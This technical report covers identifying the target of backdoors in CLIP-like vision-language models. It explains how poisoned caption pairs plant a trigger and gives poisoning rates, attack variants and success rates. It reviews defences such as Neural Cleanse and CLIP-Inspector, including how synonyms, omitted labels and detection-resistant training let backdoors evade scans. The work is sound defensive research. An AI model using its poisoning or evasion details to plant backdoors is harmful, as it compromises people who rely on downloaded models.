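# Identifying the target of a backdoor in open-vocabulary vision-language models

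## Backdoors in image-text models and what their target is

A contrastive vision-language model measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs and which is now used in systems for web search, image captioning and content moderation. Most users download such a model already trained, often from a third party that could have tampered with it. One form of tampering is a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The backdoor stays inactive until an image carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The model then matches that image to a text the attacker chose, called the target. Target identification means working out this text by examining the suspect model, without knowing the trigger.

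When a classifier has a fixed list of labels, a defender can test each one as the backdoor's possible target. CLIP accepts any text, so there is no complete list to test, and it is not obvious what kind of thing the target is. That depends on how CLIP compares images with texts.

### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, and the text encoder $g$ turns a text $t$ into a vector $g(t)$ of the same length. These vectors are embeddings, and the measure of closeness between them is cosine similarity:

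$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

The value runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors.

The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), also set out how to classify images with it without any further training, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption for each class, for instance "a photo of a dog". CLIP embeds the captions, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

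$$p(t_i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s(x,t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(s(x,t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on the best match. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes the score as 100 times the cosine, which is equivalent to $\tau = 0.01$.

In an invented but realistic example, a photograph of a dog has a cosine of 0.26 with the caption "a photo of a dog", 0.22 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.10 with "a photo of a mushroom". Multiplying by 100 gives 26, 22 and 10. The exponentials of these numbers, relative to the largest, are 1, $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$ and $e^{-16}\approx 0.0000001$. Dividing each by their sum gives the dog caption 98.2%, the cat caption 1.8% and the mushroom caption practically nothing.

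So a good match here has a cosine of about a quarter, far below 1, and a gap of 0.04 is enough to determine the answer. The probabilities also depend on which captions are included. Without the dog caption, the model would classify the same photograph as a cat with near certainty.

### Two measurements of a backdoor

Suppose the model has a backdoor aimed at mushrooms, and the dog photograph carries the trigger. The cosines might become 0.12 for the dog, 0.10 for the cat and 0.24 for the mushroom, and the softmax would give the mushroom caption more than 99.99%. These figures are modelled on results in *InverTune*, a defence that Sun, Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. The paper compared triggered images from ten classes with the text for each class. Images from the nine classes other than mushroom had cosines of 0.23 to 0.24 with the mushroom text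 and 0.08 to 0.14 with the text for their own class.

If the user's list has no mushroom caption, the model labels the triggered photograph a dog with 88% probability and nothing looks wrong, even though the trigger has moved the photograph's embedding.

Researchers describe a backdoor with two percentages. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of untriggered images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the attacker's target:

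$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target}}{\text{all triggered images from other classes}}$$

The restriction to other classes matters a little, because a model that labels a picture of a mushroom "mushroom" shows no evidence of an attack. Most studies measure both quantities on the validation images of ImageNet-1K, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. Sun and colleagues also test retrieval, where the model ranks captions for an image, and they count an attack as successful if text related to the target appears among the top ten results.

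A successful backdoor has a high ASR and barely changes CA. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) planted one in OpenAI's released CLIP that reached an ASR of 94.6% and lowered CA from 59.6% to 58.4%, so a user who checked only accuracy would have little reason to suspect it.

### How false captions create the match

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to corrupt some of the training data. CLIP trains on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. With $I_j$ and $T_j$ for the unit-length embeddings of the $j$-th image and caption, the loss is

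$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(I_j\cdot T_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(I_j\cdot T_k/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(I_k\cdot T_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(I_j\cdot T_k/\tau)}\right]$$

The first sum is small when each image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second is small when each caption lies closer to its own image than to the other images.

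This loss does not depend on whether a caption is true. If an attacker puts a small patch in the corner of a dog photograph and pairs the photograph with the caption "red mushroom in a forest", training pulls their embeddings together just as it would for a correct pair. One such pair has little effect. But if the attacker adds many, using photographs of unrelated things and captions about mushrooms, the patch is the only feature the images share. The easiest way to lower the loss on all these pairs is for the image encoder to base its embeddings on the patch rather than the rest of the picture.

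Bansal and colleagues saw this in the embeddings. They took 500 ImageNet images, made a triggered copy of each, and measured the distance between original and copy as 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The average distance was 0.4 in a clean model, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.80, and 1.62 in the poisoned model, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.19. In the poisoned model, the triggered copies also formed a separate cluster.

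Most researchers build test models in the same way. They take 500,000 pairs from CC3M (Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million captioned web images), corrupt 1,500 of them (a poisoning rate of 0.3%), and fine-tune OpenAI's CLIP on the full set. Bansal and colleagues used these numbers with "banana" as the target, and *BadCLIP++* (2026), a newer attack, uses the same rate.

Sun and colleagues chose "mushroom" as the target. They collected 131 real captions about mushrooms from CC3M and assigned them at random to the poisoned images, so each caption was used eleven or twelve times on average. Fine-tuning ran for ten epochs in batches of 128, with an average of about 0.4 poisoned pairs per batch. Counting repeats across epochs, the model was trained on 15,000 poisoned pairs in total.

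This is a fairly high poisoning rate. When Sun and colleagues varied the rate for one strong attack, the ASR was 1.3% at a rate of 0.01% (about 50 pairs), 65.5% at 0.05%, 88.3% at 0.1% and 98.4% at the usual 0.3%. Results from the standard recipe are therefore about strong backdoors. However, Bansal and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on all of CC3M with only 75 poisoned pairs, a rate of 0.0025%, and still got an ASR of 95.3%. Their training lasted 64 epochs and began at a learning rate 500 times higher, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

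### What the target can be

The simplest target is a class name. The attacker picks a label such as "banana", puts it into a template like "a photo of a banana", and pairs every poisoned image with that text. The term "target label" is accurate in this case because the attacker chose a label.

The phrase is already less precise when the attacker uses a set of captions. "Mushroom on a dead tree" and "water drops on a mushroom" have different embeddings, and training pulls the triggered images towards both of these and the embeddings of the other 129 captions. The word "mushroom" summarizes what the captions have in common, but the attacker never has to use it on its own as a caption.

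A target can also be a reference image chosen by the attacker, with no text involved. The attacker trains the image encoder to give every triggered image nearly the same embedding as the reference image. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) built such backdoors with pictures of a truck, the digit one and a "priority" traffic sign. Text is used only later, when someone compares the embedding with a list of captions to find which one scores highest.

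Each of the three corresponds to a region of the embedding space. Feng and colleagues measured how similar triggered images were to one another in a small image encoder with a reference-image target. The average cosine similarity was 0.99, compared with 0.29 for images with the same trigger in a clean encoder. They call this cluster a dense area and treat it as the counterpart of the target label in an ordinary classifier. The cluster is probably looser for text targets because, as they point out, several different sentences can express the same label.

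Triggered images also don't have to cluster with real examples of the target. Sun and colleagues found that triggered images matched the mushroom text strongly but formed a cluster separate from photographs of actual mushrooms.

The "target label" is therefore sometimes only a name for a region of embedding space, taken from whatever word list the defender uses. ImageNet's list contains both "mushroom" and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, and either would fairly describe a region defined by 131 captions about mushrooms. The ASR depends on the choice of name. If the official target is "mushroom", a triggered image that the model labels "agaric" counts as a failed attack, even though it might serve the attacker's purpose.

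### The attacks that defences face

Seven attacks recur in tests of defences. A trigger can be local, covering a small part of the image, or global, covering all of it. This matters to a defender searching for a change to the image that activates the backdoor, who must decide what shape that change may take.

Three of the seven use a local trigger:

- BadNets pastes a fixed square patch into the bottom-right corner of the image.
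- BadEncoder trains the image encoder directly, without captions, so that images with a white square get the embedding of a reference image.
- BadCLIP also uses a patch in the corner, but optimises its pixels beforehand so that triggered images already lie near the target in the clean model.

The other four change the whole image:

- Blended mixes a faint full-size noise picture into the image, at 20% strength.
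- SIG adds a pattern of sinusoidal stripes.
- WaNet warps the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber.
- BadVision adds a faint optimised perturbation that moves the image towards a target embedding, and also trains the encoder to tell this perturbation apart from unrelated noise.

In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested six of these on a ResNet-50, the same type of image encoder that Sun and colleagues used. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet before any defence.

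| Attack | Trigger | What fixes the target | ASR, Sun and colleagues | ASR, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | local | captions | 87.7% | 99.5% |
| BadEncoder | local | reference image | 80.1% | 98.0% |
| BadCLIP | local | captions | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Blended | global | captions | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| SIG | global | captions | 82.6% | 98.2% |
| WaNet | global | captions | 96.2% | not tested |
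| BadVision | global | target embedding | not tested | 84.7% |

Studies sometimes implement the same named attack differently, so comparisons between defences are safest within a single study. For BadNets, Sun and colleagues use a patch of random noise, while Wang and colleagues use a plain yellow one. The BadEncoder square measures 16 pixels a side in one study and 40 in the other.

Two unrelated attacks from 2024 share the name BadCLIP, and both appeared at the same conference. The one in the table, by Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), changes the model's own weights by fine-tuning on poisoned pairs. Other authors tend to describe it as an attack on the image encoder, where the trigger acts, but the fine-tuning covers the text encoder as well. Because the optimised patch starts out close to the target, the weights need to change only a little, which makes the backdoor hard to spot and remove.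 Defence papers therefore treat it as one of the hardest cases.

The other attack, *BadCLIP* by Bai, Gao and colleagues, leaves CLIP's weights frozen. It corrupts prompt learning, which adapts CLIP by training only the words around the class name, represented as numerical vectors. Bai and colleagues train a small network that generates these vectors for each image, so a trigger of faint noise changes the text embeddings as well as the image embedding. The target is a class name. The backdoor lies in the added network, so a defender who inspected only CLIP's two encoders would not find it. In the rest of this report, "BadCLIP" means the attack by Liang and colleagues, and *BadCLIP++* is a separate, later attack.

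### What the defender has to work with

The defender typically has a downloaded model's weights and some clean images. Sun and colleagues use 50,000 ImageNet images and Wang and colleagues use 20,000, both small amounts compared with CLIP's training data. Feng and colleagues require even less, since their method needs no labels and can use images unrelated to the model's training data. However, they assume that the trigger is fixed and works on images of every class except the target class.

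The defender does not have the trigger, the target or the poisoned pairs, and often does not know whether the model contains a backdoor. Some defences assume more, such as access to the suspicious training data, but someone who downloads a finished model rarely has that access.

A defender who has the weights can still compute how any change in the pixels moves an image's embedding, and so optimise a change that moves embeddings towards any chosen point. If there is a fixed list of labels, the defender can then search for a trigger for each one and compare the results.

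## Testing every label on a list

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) describes how to run this search on an ordinary image classifier. The method compares how much images must be changed to make the classifier assign each label to all of them. Suppose a classifier recognises 43 traffic signs and has a backdoor that makes it classify any sign carrying a small white square as "stop". A defender has to alter a good part of each image to get every sign labelled "yield", but only has to add the white square to get every sign labelled "stop". The smallest change that gives every image the target label can therefore be no larger than the trigger, which attackers keep small to avoid notice.

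For each label in turn, Neural Cleanse uses optimisation to find the smallest image change that would reproduce the effect of a backdoor targeting that label. Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse then checks whether one label needs a far smaller change than the rest.

### Finding the smallest trigger for each label

The defender starts with one label, $y_t$, and treats it as if it were the target. The candidate trigger has two parts. A pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$ gives every pixel position a number between 0 and 1. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ produces

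$$A(x)=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

A pixel keeps its original colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. Values in between blend the two, so the defender can adjust the mask by gradient descent.

Over a set $X$ of clean images, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,F(A(x))\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $F$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when $F$ assigns the stamped image to $y_t$. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its entries and roughly the number of pixels the trigger replaces. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between making the trigger work and keeping it small. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the optimisation so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. The triggers for different labels therefore work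 about equally well and differ mainly in size.

The defender repeats this for every label and records the norms.

### Deciding when a norm is too small

Norms vary from label to label even in a clean model, so the defender needs a rule for when one is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). The defender takes the median of the norms, measures how far each norm lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. For a label $i$ with norm $n_i$, the anomaly index is

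$$\text{index}_i=\frac{|n_i-\text{median}(n)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. The defender flags a label as a backdoor target if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. The second condition is needed because an unusually large norm only means that the label is hard to reach.

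The norms in this table are invented for illustration.

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 98 | 104 | 110 | 95 | 101 | 107 | 99 | 103 | 22 | 106 |
| Distance from median | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| Anomaly index | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

The median norm is 102 and the MAD is 4. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 5.93, so the ninth label has an index of 80 / 5.93, or about 13.5. The defender would flag only this label.

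The ninth label would stand out much less if the test used the mean and standard deviation instead of the median and MAD, which a single extreme value barely changes. The label's norm of 22 lowers the mean to 94.5 and raises the standard deviation to 24.5, so the label lies only about 3 standard deviations below the mean.

### Results on ordinary classifiers

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four were classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The target label had an index above 3 in all six backdoored models, and no label in a clean model reached 2.

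The recovered trigger often differed from the attacker's, so a defender can learn the target label without learning the original trigger. For the four white squares, the recovered trigger appeared in the right place, but in one face model its norm was 171, compared with 576 for the original. In the two models from the earlier attack, it appeared in a different part of the image, and its norm was less than a sixth of the original's.

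Search time grows with the number of labels. For a face model with 1,283 labels, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours on one graphics card. For the two models from the earlier attack, which had 2,622 labels each, a full search could take up to 17 days. But the ranking of the labels settles after about ten rounds of optimisation, so the defender can stop there and run the full search only on the 100 labels with the smallest norms and 100 random others needed to estimate the MAD. On the model with 1,283 labels, this cut the time to 1.3 hours and still identified the target, along with nine clean labels.

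### What the method relies on, and its errors

Neural Cleanse needs a finite list of labels that includes the target, and scores that are comparable across labels. If clean labels already differ widely in the norm of the smallest change that produces them, a small norm is weak evidence of a backdoor.

Even in the original tests, some clean labels had norms small enough to cross the threshold. The full search flagged 23 of them in the model with 1,283 labels, and the shortened search flagged one in a face model with 2,622. Some of these could be due to chance, because if the norms followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of labels would fall below the threshold, or 29 out of 1,283. However, the clean version of the same model had no flagged labels, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. Wang, Yao and colleagues consider these false alarms harmless because a defender can repair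 every flagged label with little loss of accuracy. They matter more to someone who wants to know which label the attacker chose, although the true target still had the smallest norm.

Larger triggers are harder to find because the recovered trigger grows with the original. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the target's norm could not be distinguished from those of the other labels once the trigger was larger than a 14 by 14 square. The limit depends on the model, and in a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, the search still found triggers covering 39% of the image because the clean labels needed very large changes.

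An attacker can also plant backdoors for many labels at once. In the invented example, if the first four labels also had norms of 22, half the list would be infected and the index of every infected label would fall to 0.67. In the traffic-sign model, the method became unreliable at a much smaller share, once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. Several triggers for the same label interfere less with identification. The search recovers only one trigger at a time, but it still identifies the correct label.

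Testing every label is also harder when the backdoor works only on images from certain classes. No small change then makes the model give all images the target label, so the defender has to search every pair of source and target labels, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found failures that require no special effort from the attacker, including one that affects classifiers with only two labels. If the norms are $t_1$ and $t_2$, the median is halfway between them, so both lie the same distance from it and the MAD equals that distance. The index is then always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, so Neural Cleanse can never flag a model with two labels.

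Neural Cleanse also tends to fail on deeper networks. Qiu and colleagues trained clean and backdoored versions of four architectures, with 19 to 152 layers, on two datasets. The trigger was a white shape covering 3.5% of the image, and it worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight combinations of architecture and dataset, the shallowest network on one of the datasets. In two combinations it flagged the clean model as well as the backdoored one, and in the other five it flagged neither. As the networks got deeper, the recovered triggers looked less like the white shape and more like pictures of the target class.

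### Triggers that nobody planted

Even a model without a backdoor can have a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), a single small image change, optimised on the model, that causes errors on most images and can send most of them to one label. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call it a "ghost" backdoor because it is a property of the model that no attacker put there. They note that an attacker can choose any trigger, whereas the form of a UAP depends on the model, and that a planted trigger usually has a much higher success rate.

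The second difference does not help Neural Cleanse much, since the method optimises every candidate trigger until it works almost always. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse produced a near-perfect trigger for "airplane", although the attacker had not targeted that class, and the trigger looked like an actual airplane. Pasting an airplane onto a picture is an effective way to make a classifier label it "airplane", and the loss does not rule out such patterns. Only the size of the pattern can then distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one.

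Lukas and Kerschbaum compare the suspect model with a copy fine-tuned on a small amount of trusted data to weaken any backdoor. For each label, they search for a pattern that sends images to that label in the suspect model but leaves the copy's answers correct. A natural universal adversarial perturbation should work on both models, so it scores poorly, while a planted trigger should work only on the suspect model. For BadNets, the highest score over all labels separated backdoored from clean models with an AUROC of 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on ImageNet. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The improvement depends on the repair working, and the method still has to search a list of labels.

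*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, hypothesizes that a detector's false positive rate may be correlated with the natural vulnerabilities in clean models.

### The same search on CLIP with a supplied list

A company that uses CLIP for a fixed task has a list of labels. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays an outside provider to adapt CLIP to its own classes by prompt learning. The provider could plant a backdoor in the added network, as in the attack by Bai and colleagues. Before using the model, the company gives it to an auditor with the list of classes.

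Neural Cleanse works poorly here because the trigger in Bai and colleagues' attack changes every pixel slightly. Neural Cleanse penalises the number of changed pixels, so its search tends to give a few pixels extreme values. CLIP-Inspector therefore fixes the trigger size and compares how well the triggers work, whereas Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of triggers that meet a set level of effectiveness.

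The auditor uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs that have nothing to do with the candidate classes. For each candidate class $c$, the search begins with random noise $\delta$ covering the whole image, in which no colour value may change by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 (a budget of 4/255). It then minimises a margin loss over batches $B$ of 32 photographs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

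Here $s_c(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the text for class $c$. The loss falls when the candidate class moves ahead of its strongest competitor, and the other classes don't affect it. After each step, the auditor cuts back any colour change that exceeds the budget. The search for that class ends after one pass through the photographs, which takes 32 steps.

In tests on four datasets, the changes recovered for the true target worked on 91% of images with the margin loss, 81% with ordinary cross-entropy, and 78% with a loss that only raised the candidate's own similarity.

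The unrelated photographs work nearly as well as real ones from the company's task because the attacker built the backdoor to work on any image. Their average success rate was 95%, compared with 99% for the real ones. The number of photographs matters more, as the average fell to 89% with 500 and to 60% with 100.

The auditor then measures each recovered change's ASR on separate photographs, along with the average loss during the search. A backdoor target should have a high ASR and a low loss. To combine the two, the auditor expresses each as a number of standard deviations from the mean over all candidates, written $z$, and subtracts:

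$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

Finally, the auditor standardises these scores in the same way. If the highest score is 2 or more, the auditor concludes that the model has a backdoor and suspects that the class with that score is the target.

The difference can be large, as it was on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. In a model with Bai and colleagues' backdoor, the change recovered for the target class worked on 95% of images, and the best result for any other class was 28%. In the clean model, the change for that class worked on only 8%, and the best result for any other class was 34%.

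A threshold of 2 seems low for a list of 50 classes. If a clean model's scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 50 would exceed 2 about two times in three. Yet the highest score on clean models averaged only 0.74, according to the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector*. This may be because the supplement treats a score as invalid when the recovered change works on fewer than 50% of images, and no class in the clean Caltech101 model came close to 50%. The main description of the procedure omits this condition, so an auditor who followed only that description could get more false alarms.

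### How often CLIP-Inspector names the target

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean model and four backdoored models, one per attack, on each of ten datasets. The attacks were Blended, WaNet, Bai and colleagues' method, and SIBA, which changes a small number of pixels very slightly. They compared CLIP-Inspector with adapted versions of Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor, a later method that counts changed pixels.

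CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. However, 40 of the 50 had backdoors, so a detector that flagged every model would have been right 40 times. The AUROC and the results for individual labels are therefore more informative. In the table, F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method flags the true targets and lower when it flags clean labels.

| | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor |
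|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC over the 50 models | 0.973 | 0.495 | 0.687 |
| True targets flagged, out of 40 | 37 | 4 | 24 |
| Clean labels flagged | 3 | 140 | 55 |
| Average F1 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Average top score on clean models | 0.74 | 8.87 | 3.20 |
| Time for 50 labels | under 1 hour | 6 hours | 8 hours |

Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. Its highest score averaged 8.9 on clean models and between 9.9 and 10.8 on backdoored ones, so no threshold would have separated the two well. This is partly because none of the four attacks used the compact patch that Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

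CLIP-Inspector's search assumes that the trigger is a faint change to the whole image, but it also worked for other kinds of trigger. The Blended trigger changes some colour values by at least ten times as much as the search allows, and the method still flagged the target in all ten Blended models. It did the same for SIBA, even on ImageNet, where the attacker's trigger worked on only 20% of images from the classes used in training. As with Neural Cleanse, the auditor does not need to recover the actual trigger to find the label.

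The three wrong verdicts were a false alarm on a clean model for aircraft types, a missed WaNet backdoor in a model for textures, and a missed backdoor of Bai and colleagues' type in a model for satellite images. Jindal and colleagues attribute these errors to classes that are hard to tell apart. The satellite dataset also has only ten classes, so no score can lie more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and only scores between 2 and 3 can pass the threshold of 2.

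The counts for individual labels imply one more error that the figure of 47 does not reflect. CLIP-Inspector missed the target in two satellite models, but only one of them counts as a wrong verdict. In the other, it flagged a clean label instead, so it correctly judged the model to be backdoored but named the wrong target. This error doesn't affect an auditor who only has to accept or reject the model, but it matters to anyone who plans to act on the label.

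The same search can also find backdoors in CLIP's image encoder. Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on images with Blended-style triggers, using three patterns and no prompt learning. CLIP-Inspector identified the target each time, with scores between 4.4 and 6.2. This setup is closer to the attacks that most defence studies use, but three patterns are a small sample.

Jindal and colleagues also tested CLIP-Inspector against backdoors trained to resist it. The paper's supplement reports that the method still found 8 of 10. It missed the satellite model, which scored 1.66, and a model for human actions, where the recovered change worked on only 31% of images, short of the required 50%. The texture model was counted as found, but its success rate was 32%, so it should fail the same condition, which would leave seven.

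Resisting the search reduced the trigger's average success rate from 99% to 64%. Jindal and colleagues conclude that any attempt to avoid detection would weaken the attack, but testing one such attempt is not enough to establish that.

In all of these experiments, Jindal and colleagues made sure that the true target was among the candidates. They drew 50 labels from each dataset, or used all of them if there were fewer. For ImageNet, they therefore used their knowledge of the target to reduce 1,000 classes to 50. An auditor who didn't know the target would have to test all 1,000, which would take up to 20 hours at the reported speed. That is practical, but a longer list also makes it more likely that a clean label will cross the threshold. If the target is not on the list, every label the search can return is wrong.

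## Why the list cannot be completed for an open vocabulary

A longer list can still miss the target, because with CLIP the defender has to choose the texts, and there are far too many to try.

### Counting the candidates

CLIP's text encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary has 49,152 of them, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens gives $V^k$ strings of length $k$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, use this formula for a related problem, finding a trigger that the attacker hides in the text instead of the image, but the arithmetic is the same for targets. With two tokens, the number of strings is

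$$49{,}152^2=2{,}415{,}919{,}104$$

CLIP also accepts much longer texts. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) gives the limit as 77 tokens, including one marker at each end. That leaves 75 for the text itself, and the number of possible 75-token strings has 352 digits.

The table shows how long one graphics card would need to optimise a trigger for every text on a list, assuming one minute per text.

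| List | Texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| Single tokens | 49,152 | 34 days |
| Two-token strings | 2.4 billion | 4,600 years |
| Three-token strings | 119 trillion | 226 million years |

One minute per text is optimistic. CLIP-Inspector took up to 1.2 minutes per label, and the adapted version of Neural Cleanse took about 7. InverTune's trigger inversion step took about an hour for one label in tests by Sun and colleagues and 11 minutes in tests by Wang, Cai and colleagues. At 11 minutes per text, testing every two-token string would take more than 50,000 years.

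However, most two-token strings are gibberish, such as the end of one word followed by the middle of another, and an attacker has little reason to target them. The search queries OpenAI used to collect CLIP's training data suggest a more realistic number. OpenAI looked for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, common word pairs, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. At a minute each, 500,000 texts would take 347 days on one graphics card, or three and a half days on a hundred, which a large company could afford.

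But a list this long can produce many false positives. If the scores of clean labels followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% would pass a threshold of 2 by chance, which is more than 11,000 of the 500,000. Raising the threshold would reduce this number, but the defender would then miss weaker backdoors. Even a list this long leaves out nearly all full captions, because it consists of words, names and short phrases.

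Gradient descent doesn't easily solve the problem of having too many possible targets to list. It works on images because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker, but there are no intermediate values between two tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead optimise a vector that takes the place of a token's vector. The result may not correspond to any actual word, so a defender who wants a readable target still has to translate it into words.

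### A scan that leaves out the target

A shorter list is practical, but the scan can then miss the backdoor altogether. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with a single backdoored image encoder, smaller than CLIP's, which they trained on CIFAR-10. The backdoor's target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They then trained three classifiers on top of the encoder, one for the digits in SVHN, one for the animals and vehicles in the STL-10 dataset, and one for German traffic signs.

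All three classifiers used the same backdoored encoder, but only the first had "one" among its labels. Feng and colleagues scanned the classifiers with Neural Cleanse and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to look for signs of a backdoor.

| Classifier | Includes the target? | Neural Cleanse index (flags above 2) | ABS score (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
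| Animals and vehicles | no | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | no | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners flagged the house-number classifier and passed the other two. A defender who tested the encoder only on traffic signs would have concluded it was clean.

This is one encoder, and an index of 2.18 is barely above the threshold, so the Neural Cleanse result would be weak evidence on its own. The ABS scores are much further apart.

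The clean verdicts are also a little surprising. In an encoder with this kind of backdoor, triggered images have nearly identical embeddings, so a classifier should give almost all of them the same label even if "one" is not available. Neural Cleanse might be expected to flag that label. In a separate test by Feng and colleagues, an encoder that also had a picture of a one as its target reached an ASR of 99.9% on STL-10, which has no digit classes. The triggered images therefore probably did end up in a single class. Leaving out the target may produce a clean verdict in some cases and the wrong label in others.

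Measurements by Sun and colleagues suggest that a backdoored CLIP model could also be wrongly judged clean if the list omits the target. If the mushroom text is removed from their comparison of triggered images from ten classes, the images from seven of the other nine classes match the text for their own class best. On a list without mushrooms, most of these images would keep their correct labels, and no other label would attract images from every class.

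Scanners of this type can be applied to CLIP, because any list of captions turns it into a classifier. Jindal and colleagues scanned CLIP successfully in this way, so Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that these scanners don't apply to zero-shot classification at all, on the grounds that there is no classifier to scan. But the result covers only the captions on the list, and a different user may supply different ones.

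### Labels that respond together

Even if the defender compiles a list long enough to include the target, the list will also include texts that mean nearly the same thing, such as "mushroom", "agaric", "toadstool" and "edible fungus". A backdoor aimed at one of them will draw images towards all of them. In an earlier version of the InverTune paper, Sun and colleagues point out that a backdoor in an ordinary classifier affects only the target label, which makes it possible to identify that label. In CLIP, the effect can spread over several texts.

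In one of their experiments, they optimised a perturbation on a model with a WaNet backdoor targeting "mushroom" and applied it to 50,000 ImageNet images. The share of images labelled "mushroom" rose by 26.4 percentage points, and the share labelled "agaric" rose by 26.0. If the list had contained only one of the two names, that label would probably have gained about 52 points and stood out clearly.

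Outlier tests depend on the target standing out. CLIP-Inspector, for example, measures how many standard deviations a label's score lies above the mean. In an idealised case, $m$ of the $n$ labels on a list respond equally strongly and the rest don't respond at all. Each responding label then has a score of

$$z=\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}$$

On a list of 50 labels, the score is 7.0 if one label responds, 4.9 if two respond and 3.0 if five respond. If eleven respond, it falls to 1.9, below the threshold of 2, and the test does not detect the backdoor. The backdoor is equally strong in all four cases, which differ only in how many words for its target are on the list.

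Synonyms also interfere with CLIP-Inspector's search, which depends on the margin between the candidate text and its strongest competitor. Suppose a perturbed image has a cosine of 0.24 with "mushroom" and 0.12 with the next-best label, a margin of 0.12. If the defender adds "agaric" to the list and its cosine is 0.235, the margin shrinks to 0.005, and a small change in the image is enough to switch the result. The search can partly compensate by favouring features that separate the two words, but this leaves it fewer features to use. This is consistent with CLIP-Inspector's errors, which occurred on datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart.

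A defender could group texts with similar meanings and treat each group as one candidate. That would help with obvious synonyms such as "mushroom" and "toadstool", but someone has to decide where each group ends. Whether to include "forest floor" or "mushroom soup" is less clear, and the decision affects which group stands out.

### Targets with no exact name

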